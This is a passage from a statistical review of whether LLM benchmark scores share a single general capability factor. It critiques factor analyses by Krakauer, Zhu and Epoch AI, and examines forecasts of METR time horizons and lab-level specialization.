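| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer interprets the fourth column as showing that a general factor rose and then fell. In his account, the factor was strongest while every company was scaling up the same kind of model, and weakened when companies turned to reasoning, tools and specialized training. He suggests that a second factor appeared in the last period, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

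The eigenvalues printed for the last period are impossible for a correlation matrix. With four benchmarks, the eigenvalues must add up to 4, but a 64% share makes the first one 2.56, and adding 1.88 gives 4.44. The total for the earliest period is also too high, at 4.40.

The likely cause is that Krakauer used two definitions of the standard deviation. He standardized the scores with StandardScaler, a common software routine that divides by the number of models, N, when it computes the variance, but his formula for the correlations divides by N − 1. Together these steps multiply every eigenvalue by N/(N − 1), or 4/3 for four models. Undoing this reduces 1.88 to 1.41, which is 35% of the variance, and the first two components then add up to 99%. The second eigenvalues in his appendix support this explanation. They are 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, and multiplying them by 8/7 and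 7/6 gives the 0.28 and 0.49 in his main table.

The error doesn't change the percentages, but it changes the number of factors. Krakauer used the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and found a second factor in both the earliest and the last period. After the correction, only the last period has a second factor.

### How little three or four models show

Even the corrected figures for the last period are close to what chance would produce. With four models, the correlation between two columns of random numbers is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In a random table of four models and four benchmarks, the first component captures about 60% of the variance on average and the second about a third, compared with 64% and 35% in the last period. In a random table with three models, the first component captures about 72%, compared with 79% in the earliest period.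 The "rise" starts from a period with three models, and the steepest part of the "fall" ends in a period with four.

The last period differs from random numbers mainly in that its correlations tend to be positive. Their mean is 0.43, whereas random tables of this shape have a mean of zero with a standard deviation of about 0.24. This is weak evidence that a general factor still exists among these models.

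Krakauer does not list the four models, but his other analyses show that three of them are OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so the four rows are not fully independent.

Krakauer acknowledges that his samples are small and calls his results provisional. In an appendix he tests them with parallel analysis, comparing their eigenvalues with those from 10,000 shuffled copies of his scores. The first component passed in all seven analyses, and the second in none. The first eigenvalue was 3.66 for the eight models of 2023 and early 2024, against a threshold of 2.44, and 3.21 for the seven models of April to September 2024, against a threshold of 2.56. He could not run the test on the last period and describes its two-factor structure as only "a descriptive observation".

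These two middle periods are the paper's best evidence for a general factor among models released within about a year of one another. However, the models varied in scale. The earlier group included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, a far weaker open model from Meta.

The drop from 92% to 80% between the two periods could easily be chance. If a single pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven, the difference on Fisher's scale would be 0.54, with a standard error of 0.67. Averaging over six pairs reduces this error only somewhat, because all six depend on the same few models.

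### Whether narrowing alone explains the fall

If the drops are real, restriction of range could have produced them. Across all 22 models, the first component explains 93% of the variance, which corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.91 if all pairs correlate equally. By the range-ratio formula, the general factor's standard deviation would have to be 96% of its pooled value to produce the mean correlation of 0.90 in 2023 and early 2024. It would have to be 53% of the pooled value for April to September 2024 and 28% for the last period.

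For any drop, some ratio between 0 and 1 will reproduce it, so the calculation is evidence only if the models were as close together as the ratio implies. Krakauer gives a few of the factor scores that could show whether they were. He computed the scores from five benchmarks, the original four and GPQA Diamond, for the 19 models with complete data, and rescaled them so that the weakest model scores 0 and the strongest 100.

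| Model | Period | Factor score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | March 2023 to March 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 to March 2024 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | April to September 2024 | 86 |
| o1-preview | From September 2024 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | From September 2024 | 100 |

If the 19 scores are spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is about 30 points. A range ratio of 0.28 then requires a standard deviation of about 8 points among the last four models. Two of those models score 100. If the other two matched GPT-4o's score of 86, the standard deviation would be 8 points, so the narrower range alone would explain the mean correlation of 0.43. If they scored higher, the narrower range would predict a lower correlation than Krakauer found. The scores also fit the ratio of 0.96 for 2023 and early 2024, since that group spans at least 58 of the 100 points.

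Ceiling effects probably reduced the correlations further. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated once the best models pass 90%. The curve he fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%, and the average score across his five benchmarks rose from 59% in 2023 and early 2024 to 80% in April to September 2024. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model with a 90% chance of solving each one has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Several leading models could have scores that close together.

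Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recomputed the components at each step. On the four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He explains that the early models hide the later decline because they remain in the sample. Restriction of range predicts the same pattern, since keeping the weak models in the sample keeps its range wide.

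Krakauer then tested this sequence for a change in its average level by comparing it with random reorderings of itself, and found a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004). But the sample grows by one model at a time, so successive values share all but one of their models and change slowly, while the reordered sequences jump around. Almost any gradual drift would look significant in such a test, and Krakauer acknowledges that the sequence is not a standard time series.

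On five benchmarks, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. He calls this "The Great Rotation" and considers it his most consequential result. But two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, so they weight the benchmarks almost identically. On four benchmarks, no model turned the component by more than 0.57 degrees. Removing GPT-4, a much older model, turned it by 3.35 degrees.

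### Removing the trend over time

Krakauer also fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and studied the residuals. Release date explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, with the other benchmarks in between. Removing this trend from the five benchmarks cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with a raw mean of 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks, the 90% share implies a raw mean of about 0.88.

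The range-ratio formula accounts for this drop too. A drop from 0.88 to 0.71 requires a range ratio of about 0.59, so release date would have to explain about 65% of the variance in the general factor. Release date would then explain about 57% of the variance in a typical benchmark, near the middle of the range that Krakauer found. Both sets of figures fit a single factor that rises over time and affects every benchmark.

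He interprets the 77% differently. The share for April to September 2024 on the same five benchmarks is also 77%, down from 92% in the previous period. He argues that both methods remove the shared improvement over time, and that models released within six months of one another have almost no time trend, so the decline between periods must be "real architectural divergence".

A short window also reduces the differences in general ability, which that argument leaves out. The six-month reasoning also does not fit the earlier period, which lasted 13 months. MATH scores rose by 34 points a year on his fitted line, so the earlier group still contained much of the shared improvement that the later group lacked, and its 92% partly reflects the time trend.

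### What remains after removing the factor

Krakauer argues for hidden specialization by subtracting the first component from benchmark scores and correlating the residuals. On five benchmarks, seven of the ten residual correlations are negative. He infers that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, so that knowledge trades off against code, for example. But the subtraction alone explains the correlations' mean of −0.24. When the residuals have equal variance, it also forces each benchmark's correlations with the other four to add up to −1. GPQA Diamond's are 0.59 with MATH, −0.15 with MMLU, −0.68 with HumanEval and −0.80 with GSM8K, which add up to −1.04. Since the correlation with MATH is positive, the other three have to be strongly negative on average.

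The positive pairs are more informative. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution, but difficulty explains the grouping at least as well. GSM8K's word problems need several steps of reasoning, like MATH's, but are much easier. If one ability drives all five benchmarks, scores on the easy ones rise early and then flatten, while scores on the hard ones rise later. No single straight line can fit both patterns, so the misfit appears as a second component that separates easy tests from hard ones.

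Some changes between periods are hard to explain this way. After Krakauer removed each period's first component, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.92 in 2023 and early 2024 but at only 0.13 in April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialize. With seven models in each group, the difference is about twice its standard error. That would be suggestive if he had chosen the pair in advance, but this is one of ten pairs and shows the most dramatic change he reports.

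He also finds that HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at only 0.04, and suggests that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. Only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks in that analysis, so the 95% interval around 0.04 runs from −0.64 to 0.69. Epoch AI's warning also applies here, because developers reported MMLU-Pro only for later models, which had little room left to improve on HumanEval.

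### Selecting by score or size instead of date

Two other studies compared similar models in much larger samples, though they selected them by score or size instead of release date. Both measured effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when one component captures everything, and K when K components are equally large. If K benchmarks all correlate at r, it is

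effective dimensionality = K / (1 + (K − 1)r²)

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, computed the number of dimensions for whole leaderboards and for the top half of each by average score. The number was higher for the top half in all three comparisons, which Wang describes as residual dimensions becoming visible at the frontier. The range-ratio formula shows how much of the rise to expect from the narrower range alone. The calculation finds the correlation r that matches the full leaderboard's number of dimensions, lowers r with the formula, and converts the result back to a number of dimensions. It assumes that abilities follow a bell curve.

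| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Selected group, predicted | Selected group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, top half | 6 | 1.88 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| Hugging Face, extended set, top half | 12 | 2.11 | 4.3 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench, top half | 7 | 2.63 | 4.7 | 4.74 |
| Hugging Face, larger sample, top tenth | 6 | 1.78 | 4.4 | 3.94 |

Narrowing alone predicts roughly the increase that Wang observed, and in two cases it predicts more. In the 12-benchmark set, the prediction of 4.3 lies inside Wang's 95% interval of 4.15 to 5.20. Top models on these leaderboards therefore show about as many dimensions as one would expect from a single unchanged factor. The Hugging Face leaderboards contain only open models, and LiveBench's top half has just 19 models, so this is only indirect evidence about the leading commercial systems.

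Sha and Zhao (*BenchScope*, 2026) found a less regular pattern in the 4,576 open models that Kearns also used. They sorted the models by overall score and moved a window of 500 models up the ranking. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They attribute the rise at the top to different training priorities, such as reasoning in some models and following instructions in others. The decline remained when they standardized the scores within each window to rule out an effect of narrower spread.

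Standardizing removes differences in the spread of scores, but it can't restore the variation in general ability that a narrow window excludes. The rise in the number of dimensions at the top could therefore come from narrowing or from training priorities. The fall in the middle is harder to explain by narrowing, which should increase the number. Sha and Zhao conclude that scores become more positively correlated there, but their measure depends on r², so it can't distinguish positive correlations from negative ones. A strong trade-off between two groups of benchmarks also produces a low value, and selecting models with nearly equal total scores creates trade-offs.

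Their comparison of models by size gives stronger evidence of specialization. Among all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, correlate at about 0.50. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, they correlate at −0.64. The correlation is −0.68 among the 111 models in that subset with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Narrowing the range of a single factor can weaken a positive correlation but can't reverse it. Selecting models by their total score can reverse it, but for six equally correlated benchmarks the average correlation between them can't go below −0.20. Some of these models probably had training that favoured mathematics over other reasoning. The weaker correlation among larger models suggests the trade-off may shrink with size, although 50 models are too few to be sure it would disappear among flagships.

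### The missing study

Krakauer's appears to be the only published factor analysis that separates leading models by release window. Other recent studies pool models released at different times. Haznitrama and colleagues combined 156 models in one table. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 combinations of model and effort setting from a single day's leaderboard, but the models had different release dates. Zhu notes that comparing models within one release window would control for the trend over time, but did not run that analysis.

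The factor structure among models released close together can be predicted from Zhu's figures. The first component captures 79.4% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, which implies a mean correlation of 0.78 if all pairs correlate equally. If the general factor's standard deviation within one release window is 0.4 times its standard deviation across the whole table, the mean correlation should fall to about 0.36 and the first component's share to 41%. Ten separately trained models from one window would be enough to detect a correlation of that size, since with ten models the mean of the 66 correlations among 12 unrelated benchmarks would be within about 0.08 of zero 95% of the time.

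## Whether agentic benchmarks follow the general factor

No one has yet run that comparison, so the evidence on agentic skill comes mostly from samples that mix stronger and weaker models. Researchers usually check whether a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks predict how well it works as an agent. If agentic work draws mainly on general ability, the predictions should be accurate and their errors should look random. If it is partly a separate skill, some models should consistently beat their predictions across agentic benchmarks, and others should consistently fall short.

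### Early predictions from ordinary benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reported that simple benchmarks predict agentic performance precisely. They collected scores for 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variance, and the first alone nearly 80%. They computed similar components for chat models and used them to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models and tested it on the top tenth. The curve predicted the top models' scores closely, although these were more than 10% higher than the scores used to fit it. Programming ability had a large weight in the predictions for both collections.

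The test depended on very few models, because the top tenth consisted of GPT-4 and Claude-2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. GPT-4 was far ahead of most models of its time, so almost any measure of general ability would have put it near the top. The result is good evidence that agentic scores rise with general ability over a wide range, but it provides little evidence about whether two models of equal general ability are equally good agents.

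Later studies disagree. *PACE* (2026) argues that agentic success is predictable. Fixing a bug in a software project, for example, takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests already measure all three. A carefully selected set of ordinary questions might therefore replace an expensive agentic benchmark. But if a single factor produced all the scores, careful selection would hardly matter, because any reliable questions of suitable difficulty would work.

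By contrast, *APTBench* (2025) reports mostly weak, negative correlations between five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and four agentic ones, including Terminal-Bench and two versions of τ-Bench. The paper interprets this as a sign that agentic work needs distinct skills. However, good models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so the differences between their scores on it are mostly noise.

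*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) found that six open-weight models stayed in the same broad tiers across several agentic benchmarks, but their exact order changed with the type of task and the harness. A general factor combined with large task-specific and harness-specific effects would produce this pattern.

### Zhu's five predictions

Zhu tested agentic benchmarks on a larger scale, using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot has 548 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Of these, 421 had scores on at least eight benchmarks and 96 had scores on all twelve. Most of the analysis uses the 96.

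Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks "economic" because they imitate paid work. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and judges compare the models' results in pairs. The other three economic benchmarks are Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench (a later version of τ-Bench) and τ³-Banking, in which the model must follow a large collection of bank documents. The remaining eight cover science questions, general knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

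Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5%, met |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance | 50.5%, met |
| Adjusting for date weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after date adjustment | One factor kept, not met |
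| Several factors predict economic scores better than an average does | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks gain | Gain of 0.037, met |

A single factor's share of common variance would always be 100%, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure the first one's dominance.

Writing the plan first protects against choosing thresholds to suit the results, though the protection here is modest. Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, and the evidence for this is the computer's own file records. The 15-point threshold also came from a misreading of Kearns's results, which Zhu acknowledges. Zhu kept the threshold anyway and reported that the result missed it by 0.1 points.

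### The drop after adjusting for date

Residualizing on release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no drop and with a drop twice the size of the threshold.

Other versions of the analysis gave very different numbers. Several of the 96 rows were the same model at different effort settings. Keeping one row per model left 89 rows and raised the first factor's share of common variance to 90.2% and the drop to 24.1 points. In the 58 rows with known training compute, adjusting for date gave a drop of 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute gave a drop of only 9.3. Zhu notes that the method has trouble determining the direction of the leading factor in these data. The first factor's share of common variance is therefore much less stable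 than the first component's 79% share of total variance.

Restriction of range predicts a drop in the first factor's share of about the observed size. Before the adjustment for release date, the squared loadings of the three factors summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. A straight-line fit on release date explains 47.7% of the variance in the first factor. If date affected only that factor, the adjustment would reduce 7.79 to 4.07 and leave the other two sums unchanged. The first factor's share would then be 4.07 / 6.73, or 60.5%, close to the observed 59.6%. The match is weak evidence because the interval is wide, but the drop can be explained without a change in the structure of abilities.

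### The forced three-factor solution

Parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the date adjustment. Before it, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The economic benchmarks separated only when Zhu forced a three-factor solution on the date-adjusted data, and no retention rule supported that solution.

| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
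|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (economic) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval (economic) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| τ³-Banking (economic) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench (economic) | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
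| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Because the three factors correlate with one another, these loadings are regression weights rather than correlations and can exceed 1. All four economic benchmarks load most heavily on Factor 1, which Zhu describes as agentic and work-realistic.

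The description fits Factor 3 only loosely. Two Terminal-Bench columns have loadings of 1.01 and 0.82, so the factor may mainly reflect skill at the command line. AA-Omniscience, which involves no agentic work, loads more strongly than either version of τ-Bench. The estimates are also imprecise, with intervals of 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench and 0.44 to 0.99 for GDPval. Factor 3 correlates at 0.67 with Factor 1 and at 0.72 with Factor 2, so all three still reflect a great deal of shared general ability. Zhu treats the separate economic factor as a hypothesis for a later study to confirm on new data.

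### Predicting a hidden benchmark

In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted it from the remaining eleven. Zhu divided the 96 rows into five groups, estimated the factors from four, and used the same weights to calculate factor scores for the fifth. A regression fitted to the four groups then predicted the hidden benchmark for the fifth. Repeating this for each group gave every row a prediction from a formula fitted without it. Scores are standardized, so guessing the average for every model would give an error of about 1.

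| Information used to predict economic scores | Average error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

A dominant general factor should predict almost everything, so the first factor's poor result probably comes from how Zhu calculates factor scores for this test. The formula removes much of what each factor shares with the other two, so the first score mostly reflects what is peculiar to Factor 1. The average of the other benchmarks, which Zhu uses as the baseline, is a better measure of general ability here.

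Three factors reduced the squared error left by the average score by about a sixth, from 0.225 to 0.188. This gain of 0.037 had a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was largest for τ³-Banking, at 0.056, and the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. Removing repeated models barely changed the overall gain, which became 0.038.

Exam scores, like agentic scores, contain information beyond general ability. Three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The average gain across all eight was 0.048, larger than the gain for the economic benchmarks.

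The gain also depends on the statistical method. It appeared with ridge regression and a related linear method, both of which fit weighted sums with small weights. With random forests and gradient boosting, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, three factors did worse than the average score on all four economic benchmarks, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. These tree-based methods were less accurate to begin with, and 96 rows is little data for them. They are also poor at adding inputs together, and general ability is spread over all three of Zhu's factor scores. The reversal probably comes from the method more than from the benchmarks, but the gain is not large if changing the method removes it.

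### Why the two tests disagree

Parallel analysis found no separate economic factor, but the prediction test found useful information beyond the average score. Zhu explains that the tests have different thresholds. Parallel analysis required a second eigenvalue above 1.57, and the observed value was 0.91. In the prediction test, an improvement of a few hundredths in squared error was enough for the interval to exclude zero.

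Parallel analysis sets such a high bar for a second factor that an economic factor could hardly have passed it. If all twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.78, the figure implied by Zhu's first component, except that the four economic ones correlated perfectly with one another, the second eigenvalue would be only 0.65. After the date adjustment, the range-ratio formula lowers the typical correlation to about 0.65, and four perfectly correlated economic benchmarks would still give a second eigenvalue of only 1.0. Even if benchmarks within each group correlated at 0.85, parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if economic and other benchmarks correlated below about 0.58. Keeping one factor therefore rules out a sharp split but not a moderate agentic specialization.

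The prediction test can detect much smaller effects, but it can't identify their source. When Zhu hides GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks and Terminal-Bench Hard remain in the table, so Factor 1 may predict GDPval well because it summarizes other agentic scores. Hiding all the agentic benchmarks at once would show whether exams alone can predict agentic work. Zhu calls this a sharper test but did not run it.

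The sample also includes models far from the frontier. Two of the largest errors in predicting GDPval were for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, running without reasoning, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Differences between models like these and the leaders probably account for much of the average score's 77%.

The range-ratio formula gives a rough estimate for the leading models. If their general ability varies 0.37 times as much as that of all models, the average score would explain about 32% of the variance in a typical economic benchmark, compared with 77% in the whole sample. The gain from using three factors would grow from about 4% of the variance to 11%, provided that the narrower factors vary as much among the leading models as among all models.

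### Forecasting METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons allow a stricter test because forecasters have used general indexes to predict them before METR published them. In December 2025, Epoch AI used its index to predict the 50% time horizons of three new models. Aigazine, a news site, reported the forecasts and said the index explained 92% of the variance in METR's earlier results (R² = 0.92). METR added the three models to its results page between December 2025 and February 2026. The horizons below include a correction METR made in March.

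| Model | Forecast | METR's estimate | Forecast divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 0.5 |

The model with the highest forecast had the lowest measured horizon. METR's intervals are wide enough that the true order could differ, and three models are too few to estimate a correlation. But forecast errors of this size are compatible with an R² of 0.92. If the models in the original fit typically differed from one another by a factor of 4 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the 8% of variance that the index leaves unexplained would correspond to a typical error of a factor of 1.5. That error is small compared with the differences across several years of models, but it is as large as the differences between leading models if those also typically differ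 by a factor of 1.5.

In February 2026, another forecaster tried a broader index, which added newer benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, a version of GDPval and ARC-AGI-2 (a set of abstract visual puzzles) to Epoch AI's. The forecaster related the index to METR's horizons for eight models from 2025, then predicted the horizons METR had not yet published for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

The two new models shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which they scored 63% and 65%. The rest of Opus 4.6's estimate depended heavily on a very high ARC-AGI-2 score, and its predicted horizon was much longer than GPT-5.3 Codex's. Companies tend to publish their best results, so the forecaster did not trust this gap and guessed horizons of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

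Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so one new model can change the estimates for all the others. Gemini's exceptional result on ARC-AGI-2 lowered the estimated difficulty of that benchmark, which lowered the ability estimate for Opus 4.6. The estimated difficulty of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks with a published score for GPT-5.3 Codex but not for Opus 4.6, rose, which raised the estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex. As a result, GPT-5.3 Codex narrowly overtook Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted horizon of about 11 hours.

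METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster's guess was about 40% too high for GPT-5.3 Codex and 27% too low for Opus 4.6, and the updated index ranked the two models in the wrong order. Part of the gap between them arose because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the public tasks.

If a single ability produced all the scores, a model's estimated ability would depend little on which benchmarks it had taken, apart from random error. Here, the order of two leading models changed after one more model was added to the table. Specialization could cause this, but so could random error, because each estimate was based on only three or four scores.

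Indexes with more benchmarks do not clearly solve the problem. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, uses Anthropic's private version of the index, which explained over 99% of the variance in earlier 50% horizons. From this fit, the author predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, meaning the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks of that length. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

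A follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, gives a reason not to count this as a simple failure. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the index was for the version that Anthropic launched in April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two on some cybersecurity tests. The post also revises the forecast to 4.6 hours, still about 50% above the measured horizon, because Anthropic had recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25.

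These forecasts cover a narrow kind of agentic work, since most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates, with the computer-use tasks about two years behind. Differences in level do not affect correlations, and a shared factor that rises over time would produce similar growth. But similar growth across years does not mean that the best programming model in a given month is also the best at operating a desktop.

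### Similar exam scores, different agents

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, predicted agentic behaviour from non-agentic scores alone, a comparison Zhu left out. Their sample is also closer to the frontier than Zhu's. It has 15 recent models from eight families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model seven scores from ordinary tests, such as knowledge questions, hard science problems and the use of long documents.

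They then had the models work through banking tasks in τ²-Bench and rated seven parts of the work in each conversation, including keeping track of the situation, choosing the next action, recovering from mistakes and knowing when to stop. Each part received 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success and 1 for full success.

Guo and colleagues predicted each model's ratings with a regression fitted only to models from other families. The predictions were better than guessing the average for all seven parts of the work, which is evidence that ordinary scores carry some information about agentic skill even among recent models. However, the predictions left much of the variation unexplained, and their errors were consistent across different subsets of tasks, so the errors were not just random noise between runs.

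Two of the models show how large the differences can be.

| Score out of 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Use of long documents | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| Hard science and expert questions | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| Choosing the next action | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| Recovering from mistakes | 40.7 | 58.3 |
| Knowing when to stop | 31.8 | 48.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on all seven ordinary tests and lower on all seven parts of the agentic work. Neither a single general factor with only small random errors nor restriction of range could produce this reversal.

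The ratings all come from one set of banking tasks, so the weakness could be specific to customer service or to how Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with that harness. But Gemini models also did worse than predicted on two other kinds of agentic or professional work, tested by two other groups. In Zhu's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the leading example of a model that did worse on GDPval than its other scores predicted, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, fell short of Epoch AI's forecast on METR's tasks.

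## Specialization between laboratories

Gemini models fell short of predictions in tests by three different groups, so the weakness may be shared by Google's models rather than specific to one. Epoch AI found a similar company-level pattern in Anthropic's models when it examined the variation in its benchmark data that the general factor did not explain.

### Epoch AI's second component

The analysis appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post written after the release of Gemini 3. The analyst started with the 39 benchmarks then in Epoch's index, kept those created since 2023, and included only models with at least eight scores, using each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing. The analyst filled each gap by averaging the results of the five models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks, giving closer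 matches more weight.

The first principal component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. If every pair of benchmarks correlated equally, that share would imply a correlation a little under 0.5. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest were at the level of noise. The table lists the seven benchmarks with the largest weights on each component.

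| First component | Weight | Second component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.30 | The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| Aider polyglot | 0.29 | OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 0.28 | VideoMME | −0.35 |
| LiveBench | 0.27 | OSWorld | 0.35 |
| SimpleBench | 0.27 | Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| Balrog | 0.27 | VPCT | −0.28 |
| WeirdML | 0.26 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |

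The first component has weight on many benchmarks. Five more are the hardest tier of FrontierMath (0.19), GSO-Bench (0.22), SWE-bench Verified (0.23), CadEval (0.24) and the easier tiers of FrontierMath (0.25).

The four positive weights in the second component are on agentic tests, such as doing office work in a simulated company or operating a desktop computer. The negative weights are on questions about videos and pictures and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as a description of Claude. The five models that ranked highest on the component were two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, plus Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

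GPT-4o-mini is a small model and GPT-5 was a flagship, so the component separates models by company rather than by strength. Random error is unlikely to sort ten models this neatly, but the five Claude models are not independent observations.

The method used to fill in missing scores may also have exaggerated the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so an estimate of a missing Claude score would tend to reflect their strengths. Random tables with no gaps would lack this effect, so comparing the real data with them would make the second component look more significant than it is.

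### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes different work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

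AI systems have been built with both narrow and general abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That evidence is also ambiguous, because practice in one industry might improve a model's work in others.

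To decide between the two, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained on, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a well-known unusual benchmark is more likely than average to correlate weakly with the general factor. The image puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models come close to the proposed test.

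Whether the general capability factor depends on developers' choices matters for forecasts. If it does, capabilities can keep improving across the board only as long as developers can afford to work on each one.

### Coding and science scores at ten companies

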